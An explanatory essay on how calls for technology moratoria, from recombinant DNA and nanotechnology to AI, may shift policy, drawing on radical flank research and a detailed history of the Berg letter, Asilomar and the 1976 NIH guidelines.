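# How calls for a moratorium have shifted technology policy, from genetic engineering and nanotechnology to AI

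## What is a moratorium call, and what does it mean to move the policy centre?

A moratorium suspends a specified activity until a set date or until stated conditions are met. Since the 1970s, scientists and campaigners have asked governments, funders or their own colleagues to suspend work on new technologies, including gene splicing, genetically modified crops, nanomaterials, human cloning and, since 2023, advanced AI. Authorities have sometimes agreed, but more often they have responded with milder measures, such as guidelines, licensing or a safety review.

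Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, is one example. In July 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering told the government that they saw "no case for the moratorium which some have advocated" on producing manufactured nanomaterials. Yet they also recommended that factories and laboratories treat manufactured nanoparticles as if they were hazardous, that regulators treat them as new chemicals, and that nanoparticle ingredients pass a full safety assessment before being sold in consumer products. The call for a moratorium may have helped produce these restrictions by making them look like a sensible middle position, but the toxicology alone might have led the same experts to recommend them. To judge whether a moratorium call influenced policy on any technology, we first need to define some terms that politicians and campaigners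 use loosely.

### Moratorium, ban and de facto moratorium

"Moratorium" comes from Roman law, where it meant a deferment of payment that the emperor granted by edict. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) compares twelve moratoria in diplomacy and science since the mid-twentieth century and defines the term as a temporary or provisional prohibition of some specified activity. When a moratorium ends, the activity may resume freely, resume under limits or become permanently illegal. A ban, by contrast, has no built-in end.

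Anyone who proposes a moratorium has to settle its scope, its actors and the conditions that end it. Scope includes both the activity and how much of it is covered. The British academies rejected a general halt to the production of nanomaterials, but they wanted the government to prohibit the use of loose nanoparticles for purposes such as cleaning polluted groundwater until research had shown that the benefits outweighed the risks. By Herzog and Parson's definition, that prohibition would also be a moratorium, though much narrower than a general halt.

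The actors in a moratorium are those who adopt the halt and those who must obey it. Researchers who bind themselves can rely on little beyond peer pressure, while a government or funding agency can use law or money. The end condition can be a date, an external event (such as a measured rise in temperature), a voting rule, or some mixture. If it is vague, the moratorium can effectively become a ban. The ETC Group, which campaigns against deliberate modification of the climate, asked in one document for a prohibition at least until proper governance existed, and elsewhere for a ban on all testing and deployment. Herzog and Parson place the group's demand on the border between a moratorium and a ban.

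People also sometimes mistake milder proposals for moratoriums. Corporate Watch (2004), a British group critical of big business, read the academies' call for safety assessments as in effect a moratorium on new consumer products with nanoparticles. That reading is too broad, because it would also put every medicine awaiting approval under a moratorium. A rule that requires evidence of safety before use, or that restricts use while the evidence is uncertain, is precautionary regulation.

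A de facto moratorium occurs when authorities withhold approvals although no law orders them to. In 1999 twelve member states of the European Union, enough to block new approvals of genetically modified organisms, announced that they would suspend authorisations until the Union had stricter rules on risk assessment, traceability and labelling. Most observers describe the years that followed as a moratorium. The Union's official position was that there had never been one and that it was only being prudent while it worked through complex science. In such cases the record of approvals is better evidence of a moratorium than the terms officials use.

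### Why people ask for a halt

Herzog and Parson sort moratoria by purpose into three types:

- Risk-management moratoria give experts time to study a poorly understood danger and design controls. Example: the suspension of certain recombinant DNA experiments, which join genetic material from different organisms, while scientists worked out how to contain them.
- Principled-conflict moratoria mark a partial victory for people who think an activity wrong whatever its consequences. Example: the de facto moratorium on fetal research, whose opponents objected to the use of embryos as such.
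- Bargaining moratoria stop the parties to a negotiation from grabbing advantages while they talk. Example: the freeze on new territorial claims in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959.

The purpose of a halt largely determines which compromise can satisfy the people who want it. Someone who fears a laboratory leak may accept better containment, but someone who thinks the experiment is immoral will consider containment irrelevant. Under the moratorium on commercial whaling, a scientific committee has repeatedly reported that some species could be hunted without risk of extinction, and opponents of whaling have responded by criticising its methods. Coalitions often contain both kinds of people. Those who would prefer a ban have a reason to ask for a moratorium, because the weaker demand attracts supporters who worry only about risk. When a government then offers strict regulation, it satisfies those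 supporters but not the people who wanted a ban.

Calls for a halt sometimes come from the scientists who do the risky work rather than from radicals. Some of these scientists are concerned for the public, while others calculate that a voluntary pause will calm fears and prevent harsher rules written by outsiders. Their proposal can be the moderate one from the start, so it would be a mistake to count it as an extreme demand that made another proposal look reasonable.

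Herzog and Parson chose only cases in which a halt took effect, formally or de facto, and left out mere proposals. Their framework is therefore a good guide to what moratoria are for, but a much weaker one to what happens to policy when the authorities refuse a halt.

### The policy centre and the Overton window

The policy centre is the range of measures that decision-makers and mainstream bodies treat as a reasonable compromise at a given time. Mining in Antarctica shows how far it can move in a few years. In 1988, after a decade of negotiation, the Antarctic Treaty states unanimously adopted a convention that would have allowed mineral projects, subject to rigorous environmental assessment and a consensus that no significant damage would follow. A coalition of environmental groups wanted the continent made a "world park" with no mining at all. In 1989 Australia and France announced that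 they would not ratify the convention, which could not take effect without every original treaty party. Two years later the states agreed on a fifty-year moratorium instead. The United States, which wanted to keep open the option of mining, secured a clause that lets states leave the agreement through a slow process.

The Antarctic states' compromise was regulated mining in 1988 and a moratorium by 1991. Herzog and Parson record that environmental groups counted the moratorium as a victory, though they would have preferred a complete ban. A moratorium has no fixed place on the scale from lenient to strict. It was the middle option for the Antarctic states, while a general moratorium was the extreme option for the British academies in 2004.

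People often describe such shifts in terms of the Overton window, the range of policies that someone can propose in public without others dismissing them as unthinkable. This range can shift, widen or narrow. Joseph Overton, a senior vice president of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, devised the idea in the mid-1990s. According to the Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025), he wanted to explain to potential donors how an organisation that neither fights elections nor votes on laws could still influence policy. He arranged the options on any issue from least to most government interference and argued that politicians can support only a limited range of them without risking a backlash from voters. His colleagues named the window after him when he died in 2003.

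People who refer to the Overton window often claim that a sufficiently extreme demand pulls the window towards itself. The Mackinac Center does not make that claim in its own explanation of the model. It attributes most movement to slow changes in social values and norms, and says that politicians rarely shift the window through their own boldness. Its example of successful advocacy is the American campaign against drunk driving, which took decades and asked for specific measures: a higher drinking age and lower blood alcohol limits. Anyone who argues that calls for a halt make milder rules acceptable needs evidence beyond the popularity of Overton's metaphor.

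The window and the centre can also move separately. Legislators may spend a year debating a ban that nobody would previously have mentioned, then pass the bill they had already planned. In that case the window has widened but the centre has not moved. Speeches and press coverage can reveal the wider window, but only drafts, votes and the options that official bodies recommend can show whether the centre moved.

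### Four outcomes that people confuse

Sometimes the authorities adopt the proposed halt. The call has then achieved its stated aim, and there is no need to assume that it worked by making another proposal look moderate.

Sometimes officials refuse the halt and adopt milder rules. This outcome is the hardest to interpret because it could mean that the call moved the policy centre, or that officials ignored the call and were going to regulate anyway.

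A call can also change the agenda without changing the rules. For example, parliaments may hold hearings, ministers may commission inquiries, and funders may pay for safety research. The 2004 British report changed only the agenda when it was published, because the two academies behind it could recommend restrictions but not impose them. Such a report changes policy only if a regulator acts on it, though campaigners tend to count the report itself as a policy change.

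Lastly, a call for a halt can hurt moderates. Officials may group people who want modest controls with people who want a halt and refuse both, or they may put off any decision because the subject has become too controversial. Herzog and Parson feared something like this for climate engineering, the deliberate modification of the global climate. They wrote that research that could inform sensible rules was not happening, and that premature calls for very burdensome restrictions might be stifling it. Sociologists call the influence of a movement's more extreme groups on its moderate groups the radical flank effect, and it can help or harm the moderates.

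A campaign may produce different outcomes in different countries, or in the same country at different times. France announced a moratorium on nuclear testing in 1992, resumed tests in 1995 and soon stopped again after international protests. Any assessment of whether a call for a moratorium worked therefore needs to specify the country and the date.

None of these outcomes, including a shift towards caution, is good or bad in itself. Restrictions can prevent an accident, but they can also delay a useful product or the research that would show whether the danger is real. Herzog and Parson point out that with climate engineering it is unclear which course is cautious, since there are risks both in intervening in the climate and in leaving global warming unchecked. Whether a campaign moved policy is a separate question from whether it should have.

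### Telling influence from coincidence

To say that a call for a halt influenced policy is to say that policy would have been different without it. Nobody can observe that directly, and the research on advocacy gives no reason to presume influence. Amenta, Caren and colleagues note in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* that most studies find the largest movements had an effect, but a call for a moratorium may come from a dozen scientists or one small organisation. *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024), a review of two decades of articles from 68 journals, found that most often neither public opinion nor advocacy influenced policy. It had not passed peer review when it appeared, and it warns that the underlying studies make almost no effort to generalise. Still, "no effect" is a sensible starting assumption, and four tests help to judge whether the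 evidence in each case should change it.

The easiest test is whether the call came before the change, though this can only rule claims out. The relevant date is when officials began to prepare a measure, which may be years before they adopted it. European law had required approval for releases of genetically modified organisms since 1990, so the halt of 1999 cannot explain that requirement. Even the stricter law of 2001 had roots in a review that the European Commission published in 1996, three years before the halt, although earlier campaigning may have prompted that review.

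One test is whether documents show decision-makers placing themselves between the call and inaction. The academies did this on nanotechnology when they saw no case for a moratorium "given appropriate regulation and research", offering regulation as the alternative to a halt. It does not follow that they would have recommended less had nobody asked for one. Officials like to present their decisions as the middle way, so a draft that changed after the call is stronger evidence than a speech that mentions it. Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, set a demanding standard, counting influence when non-governmental organisations intentionally transmit information that alters negotiators' behaviour. This avoids mistaking a campaigner's presence for power, but it may miss indirect influence, where a radical group gives negotiators no new information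 and only makes someone else's proposal look moderate.

One way to judge whether a campaign mattered is to look at comparable places that had none. If a country with similar science, industry and law adopted the same restrictions although nobody there had demanded a halt, the demand probably mattered little. But governments copy one another, which makes the comparison less reliable. France's testing moratorium followed large protests and the rise of its Green Party, and it influenced the United States Congress, which approved a one-year halt of its own. A country with no campaign may thus have acted because of a campaign elsewhere, and a simple comparison would wrongly treat its restrictions as evidence that the campaign had little influence.

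It is hard to tell whether an accident, a scandal or expert opinion could explain the change in policy on its own. In the Soviet Union a nuclear test in 1989 leaked radiation, protests followed, and in 1991 the authorities closed the main test site and announced a moratorium. The leak and the anti-nuclear movement may each have needed the other to have any effect, and a single case cannot show how much each contributed. The effect of expert opinion is even harder to isolate, because the experts are sometimes the people who called for the halt. The academies had evidence that at least some nanoparticles are more toxic, weight for weight, than larger particles of the same chemical, which is a sufficient reason to test them even without a campaign.

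Even a case that passes all four tests does not prove that the call caused the shift in policy. The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies social movements, argues that any one historical case supports only uncertain conclusions about cause, and that a pattern found across several movements is much stronger evidence. This is the main reason to compare many technologies, although the cases are not independent. At workshops on nanotechnology held by the British academies, members of the public compared it with genetically modified organisms and nuclear power. Some of the caution about nanotechnology may therefore have come from the earlier fight over genetically modified crops.

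## Why might demanding a halt make milder rules easier to accept?

A government can refuse a moratorium and still adopt stricter rules than it had planned. Sociologists have looked mainly at protest movements to explain how a refused demand could contribute to such a result. The American sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the term "radical flank effect" in 1984, in a study of who gave money to the civil rights movement. Others had already noticed similar patterns among feminists, trade unionists and opponents of nuclear power.

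According to Haines's encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects*, whether a group is radical depends on how legitimate outsiders find its objectives, rhetoric and tactics. A petition for a moratorium from leading scientists may therefore not look radical, even if it asks for more than anyone else does.

### Five mechanisms

Few people have a fixed idea of how strict a rule on gene splicing should be, so they judge a proposal partly by comparing it with others. Suppose reformers want to require laboratories to get a licence for certain experiments. Licensing is the strict option if the only alternative is no new rule, but it becomes the middle option once someone proposes stopping the experiments altogether. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. The activist magazine Waging Nonviolence (2022) calls the mechanism "fairly intuitive", and it appeals to campaigners on many issues, including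 AI.

Contrast with hardliners can also change how people feel about reformers. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, argue that most people think of themselves as reasonable and feel closer to groups that seem reasonable too. A voter who worries about gene splicing but dislikes the hardliners may come to see the reformers as people like her, and sign their petition or give them money. She may also assume that other people prefer the reformers, which makes it easier to support them openly.

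In bargaining, a company may accept licensing that it still thinks excessive because it fears something worse. Suppose licensing would cost the company £10 million and a halt £100 million. If the company believes that fighting the licence would leave a one in five chance of a halt, and otherwise no new rule, then fighting has an expected cost of £20 million and the licence is cheaper. If it puts the chance at one in twenty, the expected cost is £5 million and it will fight. In this example, the threat works only if the company thinks a halt more likely than one in ten, whereas a proposal with no chance of success might still make licensing look mild by contrast. The company also has little reason to concede if campaigners would demand a halt just as loudly after licensing came in. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*,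 describe a related idea from earlier research, in which radicals provoke a crisis and the authorities resolve it in favour of the moderates.

A call for a halt can also bring a technology to ministers' attention, perhaps years before routine work would have. Ministers deal with few subjects at a time, and a demand to stop something is short, easy to report and awkward to ignore. Officials then look for something they can do quickly, which helps reformers who have draft rules ready, though industry lobbyists may have their own draft. The demand has had more effect on when the government acts than on how strict its rules are.

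Lastly, demanding a halt can shift the burden of proof. A new activity normally goes ahead until critics show that it does harm, while under a moratorium it stops until its supporters meet the conditions for resuming. Officials who reject a moratorium have to explain why it is safe to continue, and if they lack the evidence, they may ask developers to supply it. This is close to precautionary regulation, which requires developers to show that each product is safe. The British academies took roughly this position on nanotechnology in 2004. Officials can also reply that the existing evidence is good enough, which leaves the burden with the critics.

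These mechanisms would have different observable effects. If contrast or identification played a role, the reformers or their proposal should have become more popular. If bargaining did, companies should have dropped their opposition to milder rules even though public opinion had not changed. Agenda-setting should affect the timing of a bill, and a shifted burden of proof should affect the evidence the bill requires from developers.

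### Discredit by association

A demand for a halt can also make moderate reformers look worse. An official may put them in the same category as the people who want a halt, such as "opponents of science", rather than contrasting the two groups. She then sees the reformers' licensing plan as a first step towards a ban and trusts their evidence less. Psychologists call this assimilation, and Simpson and colleagues also describe it as guilt by association. Opponents of regulation have good reason to encourage it by treating the two groups as one. Reformers can resist by publicly rejecting the halt, but they risk a quarrel with people whose support they may need later.

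*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, reports this kind of damage in three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Extreme tactics, such as blocking traffic or damaging property, lowered support for the cause because people identified less with the movement. In two further studies, political activists were willing to use such tactics because they thought these would win the public over. The researchers use the term "activist's dilemma" for the tendency of actions that attract attention to reduce support.

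More recent work suggests that radical tactics may reduce support only for the radicals themselves. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with 511 British adults. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded and spray-painted property. The extreme tactics alienated people from the activists, but the researchers found no evidence of lower support for the wider climate movement.

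How journalists describe a protest may also matter. Testori (2026) found in *Do Words Matter* that people's evaluations of climate activism correlate with media framing and tactics, and also with their willingness to bear costs for climate action.

All three studies are about what protesters do. A scientist who signs an open letter calling for a moratorium does not block roads, so the results may overstate how much her demand could harm moderates.

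### A weighted average of voices

A small model shows how these effects can add up or cancel out. Place every position on a scale of strictness from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a complete halt), and assume that policy is the average of the positions that decision-makers hear, weighted by how much attention each receives:

policy = (weight₁ × position₁) + (weight₂ × position₂) + …, where the weights add up to 1.

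Suppose, with invented numbers, that industry wants policy set at 2 and has a weight of 0.6, while reformers want it set at 5 and have a weight of 0.4. Policy then settles at the weighted average, 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2. The table compares this starting point with three ways a halt demand might change it.

| Situation | Industry's weight (position 2) | Reformers' weight (position 5) | Halt demand's weight (position 10) | Policy |
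|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody demands a halt | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 3.20 |
| The demand takes attention from both sides in proportion | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 3.88 |
| Officials ignore the demand but take reformers more seriously | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 3.50 |
| The demand discredits the reformers | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 3.15 |

When the halt demand receives a tenth of the attention, policy rises to 3.88, closer to the 5 that reformers want, but the reformers' influence falls from 0.40 to 0.36. Policy becomes stricter because officials give some weight to the halt itself. Through contrast, the halt demand could instead raise policy to 3.5 by making the reformers more credible, even if officials gave the halt no weight. A historian who sees only that the rules became stricter cannot tell which of these happened.

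In the case where the demand backfires, policy ends at 3.15, slightly below the starting point. With the halt demand weighted at 0.05 and industry taking up the rest, the reformers' weight must fall from 0.40 to below about 0.27 before policy becomes more lenient than it would have been without the demand. The halt demand's own weight offsets any smaller loss.

The assumption that policy settles at the average of everyone's positions fits a negotiation, where everyone has to be given something, better than it fits a vote. Suppose five legislators prefer rules at 2, 2, 3, 5 and 5 on a scale where 10 is a complete halt, and each votes for whichever option is closer to their own position. A rule at 3 beats any other in a majority vote, because the middle legislator has two colleagues on her side. If one of the legislators at 5 joins the call for a halt and moves to 10, the average rises from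 3.4 to 4.4, but a rule at 3 still wins. Campaigners outside the legislature affect the result only if they change somebody's vote. Persuading the legislator at 3 to move to 5 would raise the winning rule to 5, while frightening one of the legislators at 5 into moving to 2 would lower it to 2.

### Haines and the money of the civil rights movement

*Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970* (Haines, 1988) challenged the common view that black radicals had harmed the civil rights movement by provoking a white backlash. Haines measured the income that seven organisations received from outside sources between 1952 and 1970. They ranged from the National Urban League and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) at the moderate end to the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) at the radical end.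 Haines reasoned that if radicals had discredited the whole cause, donors should have stopped funding the moderates.

Outside income for moderate civil rights groups generally rose from 1957 onwards, and income for the movement as a whole rose sharply in the 1960s. After 1965, income generally fell for the more radical SNCC and CORE. Haines concluded that the emergence of radical alternatives had led white donors to support groups they had once considered radical.

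Haines's data do not fully support this conclusion. Morgan (1990) points out in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of the book, that 46 percent of the income figures are estimates or missing. Haines also left the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims out of the income analysis, although he argued that their growing appeal made moderates more acceptable. The moderates' income began to rise in 1957, three years before students founded SNCC, so SNCC cannot explain the start of the trend. And because the whole movement's income grew so much, moderates may have benefited from growing public concern about segregation, whether or not people compared them with radicals.

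More money does not always help a group achieve its original aims. *The Price of Civil Rights* traces a large shift in the NAACP's agenda to the actions of its biggest funder, the American Fund for Public Service. A moderate group that attracts new donors may end up asking for what those donors want.

Haines's second argument, from legislation, bears more directly on whether demanding a halt can produce milder rules. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, when many black Americans seemed to be giving up on gradual, legal methods. The laws met old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League, such as integrated schools and protection of the right to vote. On Haines's account, officials had to choose between radical and moderate demands, and they chose the moderate ones. This resembles the bargaining mechanism, and the timing fits.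 But moderate organisations were also lobbying and protesting in those years, and without a comparable country or period that had only moderates, nobody can say how much the radicals added.

### Radical tactics or radical demands?

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers randomly choose who hears about the radicals. Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. In the first, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group whose agenda and tactics the researchers varied separately. The agenda was either moderate (better conditions on factory farms and less meat) or radical (an end to all human use of animals for food). The tactics were either peaceful, such as marches and teach-ins, or radical, such as blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks with animal blood. Everyone then read the same description of another, moderate group and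 rated it.

The second experiment repeated this design with 1,656 people and two climate groups. The radical agenda was to end all fossil fuels within a year, and the radical tactics included damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars. The table shows average support for the moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone within each experiment.

| What participants had read about the other group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
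|---|---|---|
| Moderate agenda, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Moderate agenda, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical agenda, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical agenda, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.80 |

Radical tactics raised average support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.31 to 73.15 in the second. Both differences are statistically significant but small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. In the climate experiment, willingness to sign a petition or attend an event for the moderates also rose, from 48.88 to 53.13. People who had read about radical tactics also saw the moderates' own tactics as less radical, as the contrast mechanism predicts. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

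A radical agenda had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. It made people identify more with the moderate animal rights group, but not with the moderate climate group. This matters for moratorium calls because a scientist or campaigner who asks for a halt usually combines a radical demand with peaceful tactics. With that combination, support for the moderates was slightly higher than when both groups were moderate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

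The demand also reduced support for the animal rights group that made it. Support averaged 2.53 when the group wanted to end all use of animals for food, compared with 4.46 when it wanted reform. Radical tactics made less difference, with average support of 2.99 when the group used them and 3.94 when it did not. On this evidence, a peaceful group that demands a halt may lose public support without increasing support for moderates by much.

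Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders treat actions as more reliable information than mission statements. That is plausible, but their design may also have made an effect of tactics easier to detect. In the climate experiment, the two versions of the tactics differed by 46 points in how radical people found them, and the two versions of the agenda by only 26. A more radical agenda might have had a measurable effect. The researchers acknowledge that participants read about both groups within minutes, which makes contrast more likely than if weeks had passed. They also found signs of discredit by association in the climate experiment, but stronger positive effects outweighed it.

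*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments carried out before the researchers had access to the results of Simpson and colleagues. The experiments varied only how radical the tactics were, not the demands, so they cannot settle whether radical demands make milder ones easier to accept. In the British experiment, 485 people read an invented news article about two groups protesting against a university's cuts to sustainable catering. Average support for the peaceful group was 3.36 out of 7 when the other group was also peaceful and 4.12 when the other group harassed people and injured a guard. The difference was half a standard deviation, several times larger than the effect Simpson and colleagues found.

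In the American study, with 455 people and a campaign against fracking, the peaceful group gained only 0.16 of a standard deviation. This gain was not statistically significant overall, only among people who already sympathised with environmental causes. The violent group lost about half a standard deviation compared with a version in which both groups were violent. The results may differ from those of the British study because the American article described the two groups as former allies who had split over tactics, while the British article mentioned no shared past.

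The large British effect may not be reliable. *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) used the same story with 127 Americans and found almost no difference in support for the peaceful group (0.03 of a standard deviation). Kane chose the sample size to detect an effect as large as the British one. Reliably detecting the smaller effect that Simpson and colleagues found would take about 1,600 participants, so the replication was too small to test that effect reliably.

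### Just Stop Oil, before and after

Real campaigns reach people through news reports over days or weeks, usually alongside other events. The British group Just Stop Oil demanded that the government halt licensing of new oil and gas production, but it pursued that demand with disruptive tactics. From 7 to 11 November 2022, its activists climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic.

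Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after that week. According to a summary by Social Change Lab, the research organisation behind the survey, the share who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. This link is better evidence of a flank effect than the overall rise, because the COP27 climate summit was in the news during the same fortnight and could have lifted support for environmental groups in general. But the protests may not have caused it, since people who became more interested in the climate that month may have both paid more attention to the protests and warmed to Friends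 of the Earth. Asking about both groups in one survey may also have sharpened the contrast between them.

Support for climate policies rose too, from 4.28 to 4.49 on a seven-point scale, but the rise was no greater among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. If anything it was smaller, though not significantly. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to COP27. They also saw weak signs of polarisation, with climate sceptics becoming slightly less supportive of climate policies, and sympathisers slightly more supportive, as they learned more about the protesters.

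Sympathy for a moderate group therefore did not turn into support for policy, at least within two weeks. Even a rise in policy support would have been hard to interpret, because the *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions* covered both an end to new oil and gas licences, which was Just Stop Oil's own demand, and a publicly funded home insulation programme. A combined score cannot show whether people moved towards the halt or towards something milder.

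Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, studied the campaign over a longer period using media coverage and opinion surveys. They concluded that it did little to broaden public awareness of climate change but made new oil and gas licences a more prominent issue, which politicians had to address in public. This is evidence of agenda-setting. They found no sign that the protests had turned the public or policymakers against Britain's net zero policies, but the effects on support for the climate movement and on state repression were less clear. In March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced that it would end its disruptive protests, claiming it had achieved its demand on licences. The issue's prominence and the group's claim are consistent with the campaign having influenced the government, but they do not rule out that ministers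 had other reasons for their policy on licences.

### Weak flanks, strong flanks and decisions

In the weighted average, a louder call for a halt always makes policy stricter as long as reformers keep their share of the remaining attention. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper in political science, argues that in real movements the effect depends on how strong the radical flank is. A weak flank makes the centre of the movement look moderate and lets the two play good cop and bad cop, but a strong one damages the movement's credibility, muddles its message and makes it harder for moderates to deny involvement in the radicals' actions.

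The paper tests this on the Israeli settlement movement, using interviews and data on settlements and on attacks against Palestinian mosques and property. It finds that radical groups helped expand Israeli control in the West Bank when the groups were weak, from 1967 to 1983 and again after 1997. When they were strong, from 1990 to 1996, they hurt the settlers' reputation, electoral prospects and geographical spread. A single movement in which some radicals used violence is a weak basis for predictions about biotechnology petitions. Still, the finding is a reason to ask how large the halt camp was in each case and whether officials could distinguish it from the reformers.

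Other researchers have studied outcomes beyond public opinion. *Are You One of Those Women?* (McCammon, Bergner and Arch, 2015) examined the campaign for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment in Texas from the late 1950s to the early 1970s, and found that conflict between women's groups could help activists by producing a radical flank effect. *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns* (2015) compared many campaigns for aims such as regime change. Dasch and colleagues summarise its results as showing that violent flanks were associated with more political progress but also with more repression of both moderates and radicals. Chenoweth and Schock found no significant effect of armed flanks on the success of mass nonviolent campaigns. Grandy and Hiatt note that scholars have only recently begun to examine how combinations of activists' tactics affect organisations,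 directly or through the state.

Most of this research is about movements that confront a government or a company in public. Rules on a new technology often come from a regulator who works on them for years, reads technical evidence and negotiates with industry. Contrast may affect a regulator like this less than someone who has just heard of the issue. The experiments and surveys measure feelings about groups, either within minutes or over about two weeks. They leave out bargaining and the burden of proof, which depend on companies and officials. None of the researchers set out to test whether hearing a demand for a halt makes the public or regulators more willing to accept a particular milder rule.

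## What did the recombinant DNA moratorium lead to?

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, such as a toad gene and bacterial DNA. A bacterium that takes up the combined DNA copies it each time it divides, so researchers can study the foreign gene or make a useful protein from it.

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off some recombinant DNA experiments. They also asked for regulation, and in June 1976 the US government issued detailed safety rules for the field. The call for a halt may therefore not have produced the rules by itself. If a radical flank made American policy stricter, it was the outsiders who later asked for more than these scientists had.

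### The Berg letter

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, postponed part of one of his own experiments three years before he asked other scientists to postpone theirs. In 1971 he was planning to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts how Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, telephoned Berg to object. Berg asked other scientists for their views and then postponed the part that involved *E. coli*. Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, in 1975, so he knew the controversy from the inside but also had his own decisions to defend.

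New enzymes soon made DNA much easier to join. At a conference in June 1973, scientists voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee that would study the hazards and recommend actions or guidelines. The Academy put Berg in charge. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

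- Type 1: making new plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, if these might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have.
- Type 2: joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

Berg and his colleagues wanted scientists to weigh experiments with other animal DNA carefully, but did not ask for a halt to them. They also asked NIH to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They acknowledged that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

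Herzog and Parson report that all researchers observed the moratorium, although some thought the hazards too small to justify it. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, scientists in other disciplines had never voluntarily suspended experiments in a new field.

The moratorium probably sped up the response to a demand for guidelines that scientists had already expressed in 1973. NIH set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974, less than three months after the letter appeared. There was no separate group of moderates at this stage whose proposal could look better by comparison.

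### Asilomar

About 150 molecular biologists met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the moratorium. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted to end it without the detailed categories of restriction a working group had proposed. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, wanted to delay experiments with animal viruses until researchers had developed safer carriers for the DNA.

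The British biologist Sydney Brenner urged researchers to use bacteria and viruses too weak to survive if they escaped, which would reduce the risk without stopping the work. This biological containment would add to physical containment, such as sealed laboratories, which had been the main focus of discussion until then.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers discussed what might happen if somebody got hurt, including negligence suits and workers' compensation. One suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over recombinant DNA research. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to agree on rules themselves. This resembles the bargaining mechanism, in which people accept a restriction because they fear a worse one. But the scientists feared lawsuits and government control, a threat that did not depend on campaigners demanding a halt.

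On the same day, conference participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The signatories, who included the geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own. They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had more say. Participants did not formally discuss the letter at the conference.

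The next morning an overwhelming majority agreed that the pause was over and that work should proceed with safeguards matched to the estimated risk. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including Watson, who wanted fewer restrictions. The conference still advised against experiments with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms and experiments that used more than ten litres of culture. The general moratorium had lasted about seven months. The day after the conference, the new NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

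### The guidelines of 1976

NIH replaced the interim rules with full guidelines in June 1976. These set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. P1 meant little more than good laboratory practice. P3 required controlled access and lower air pressure, so that air flowed into the laboratory. P4 added air locks, showers, changes of clothing and treatment of waste and air. EK1 allowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, while EK2 required researchers to weaken the strain until no more than about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

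Each experiment required a particular combination of containment levels, and scientists who ignored the NIH guidelines could lose their NIH funding. NIH banned several kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of organisms with recombinant DNA into the environment. Officials chose guidelines over binding regulations because they wanted rules they could change, and because they feared that support for the Asilomar rules would erode if they took too long to act.

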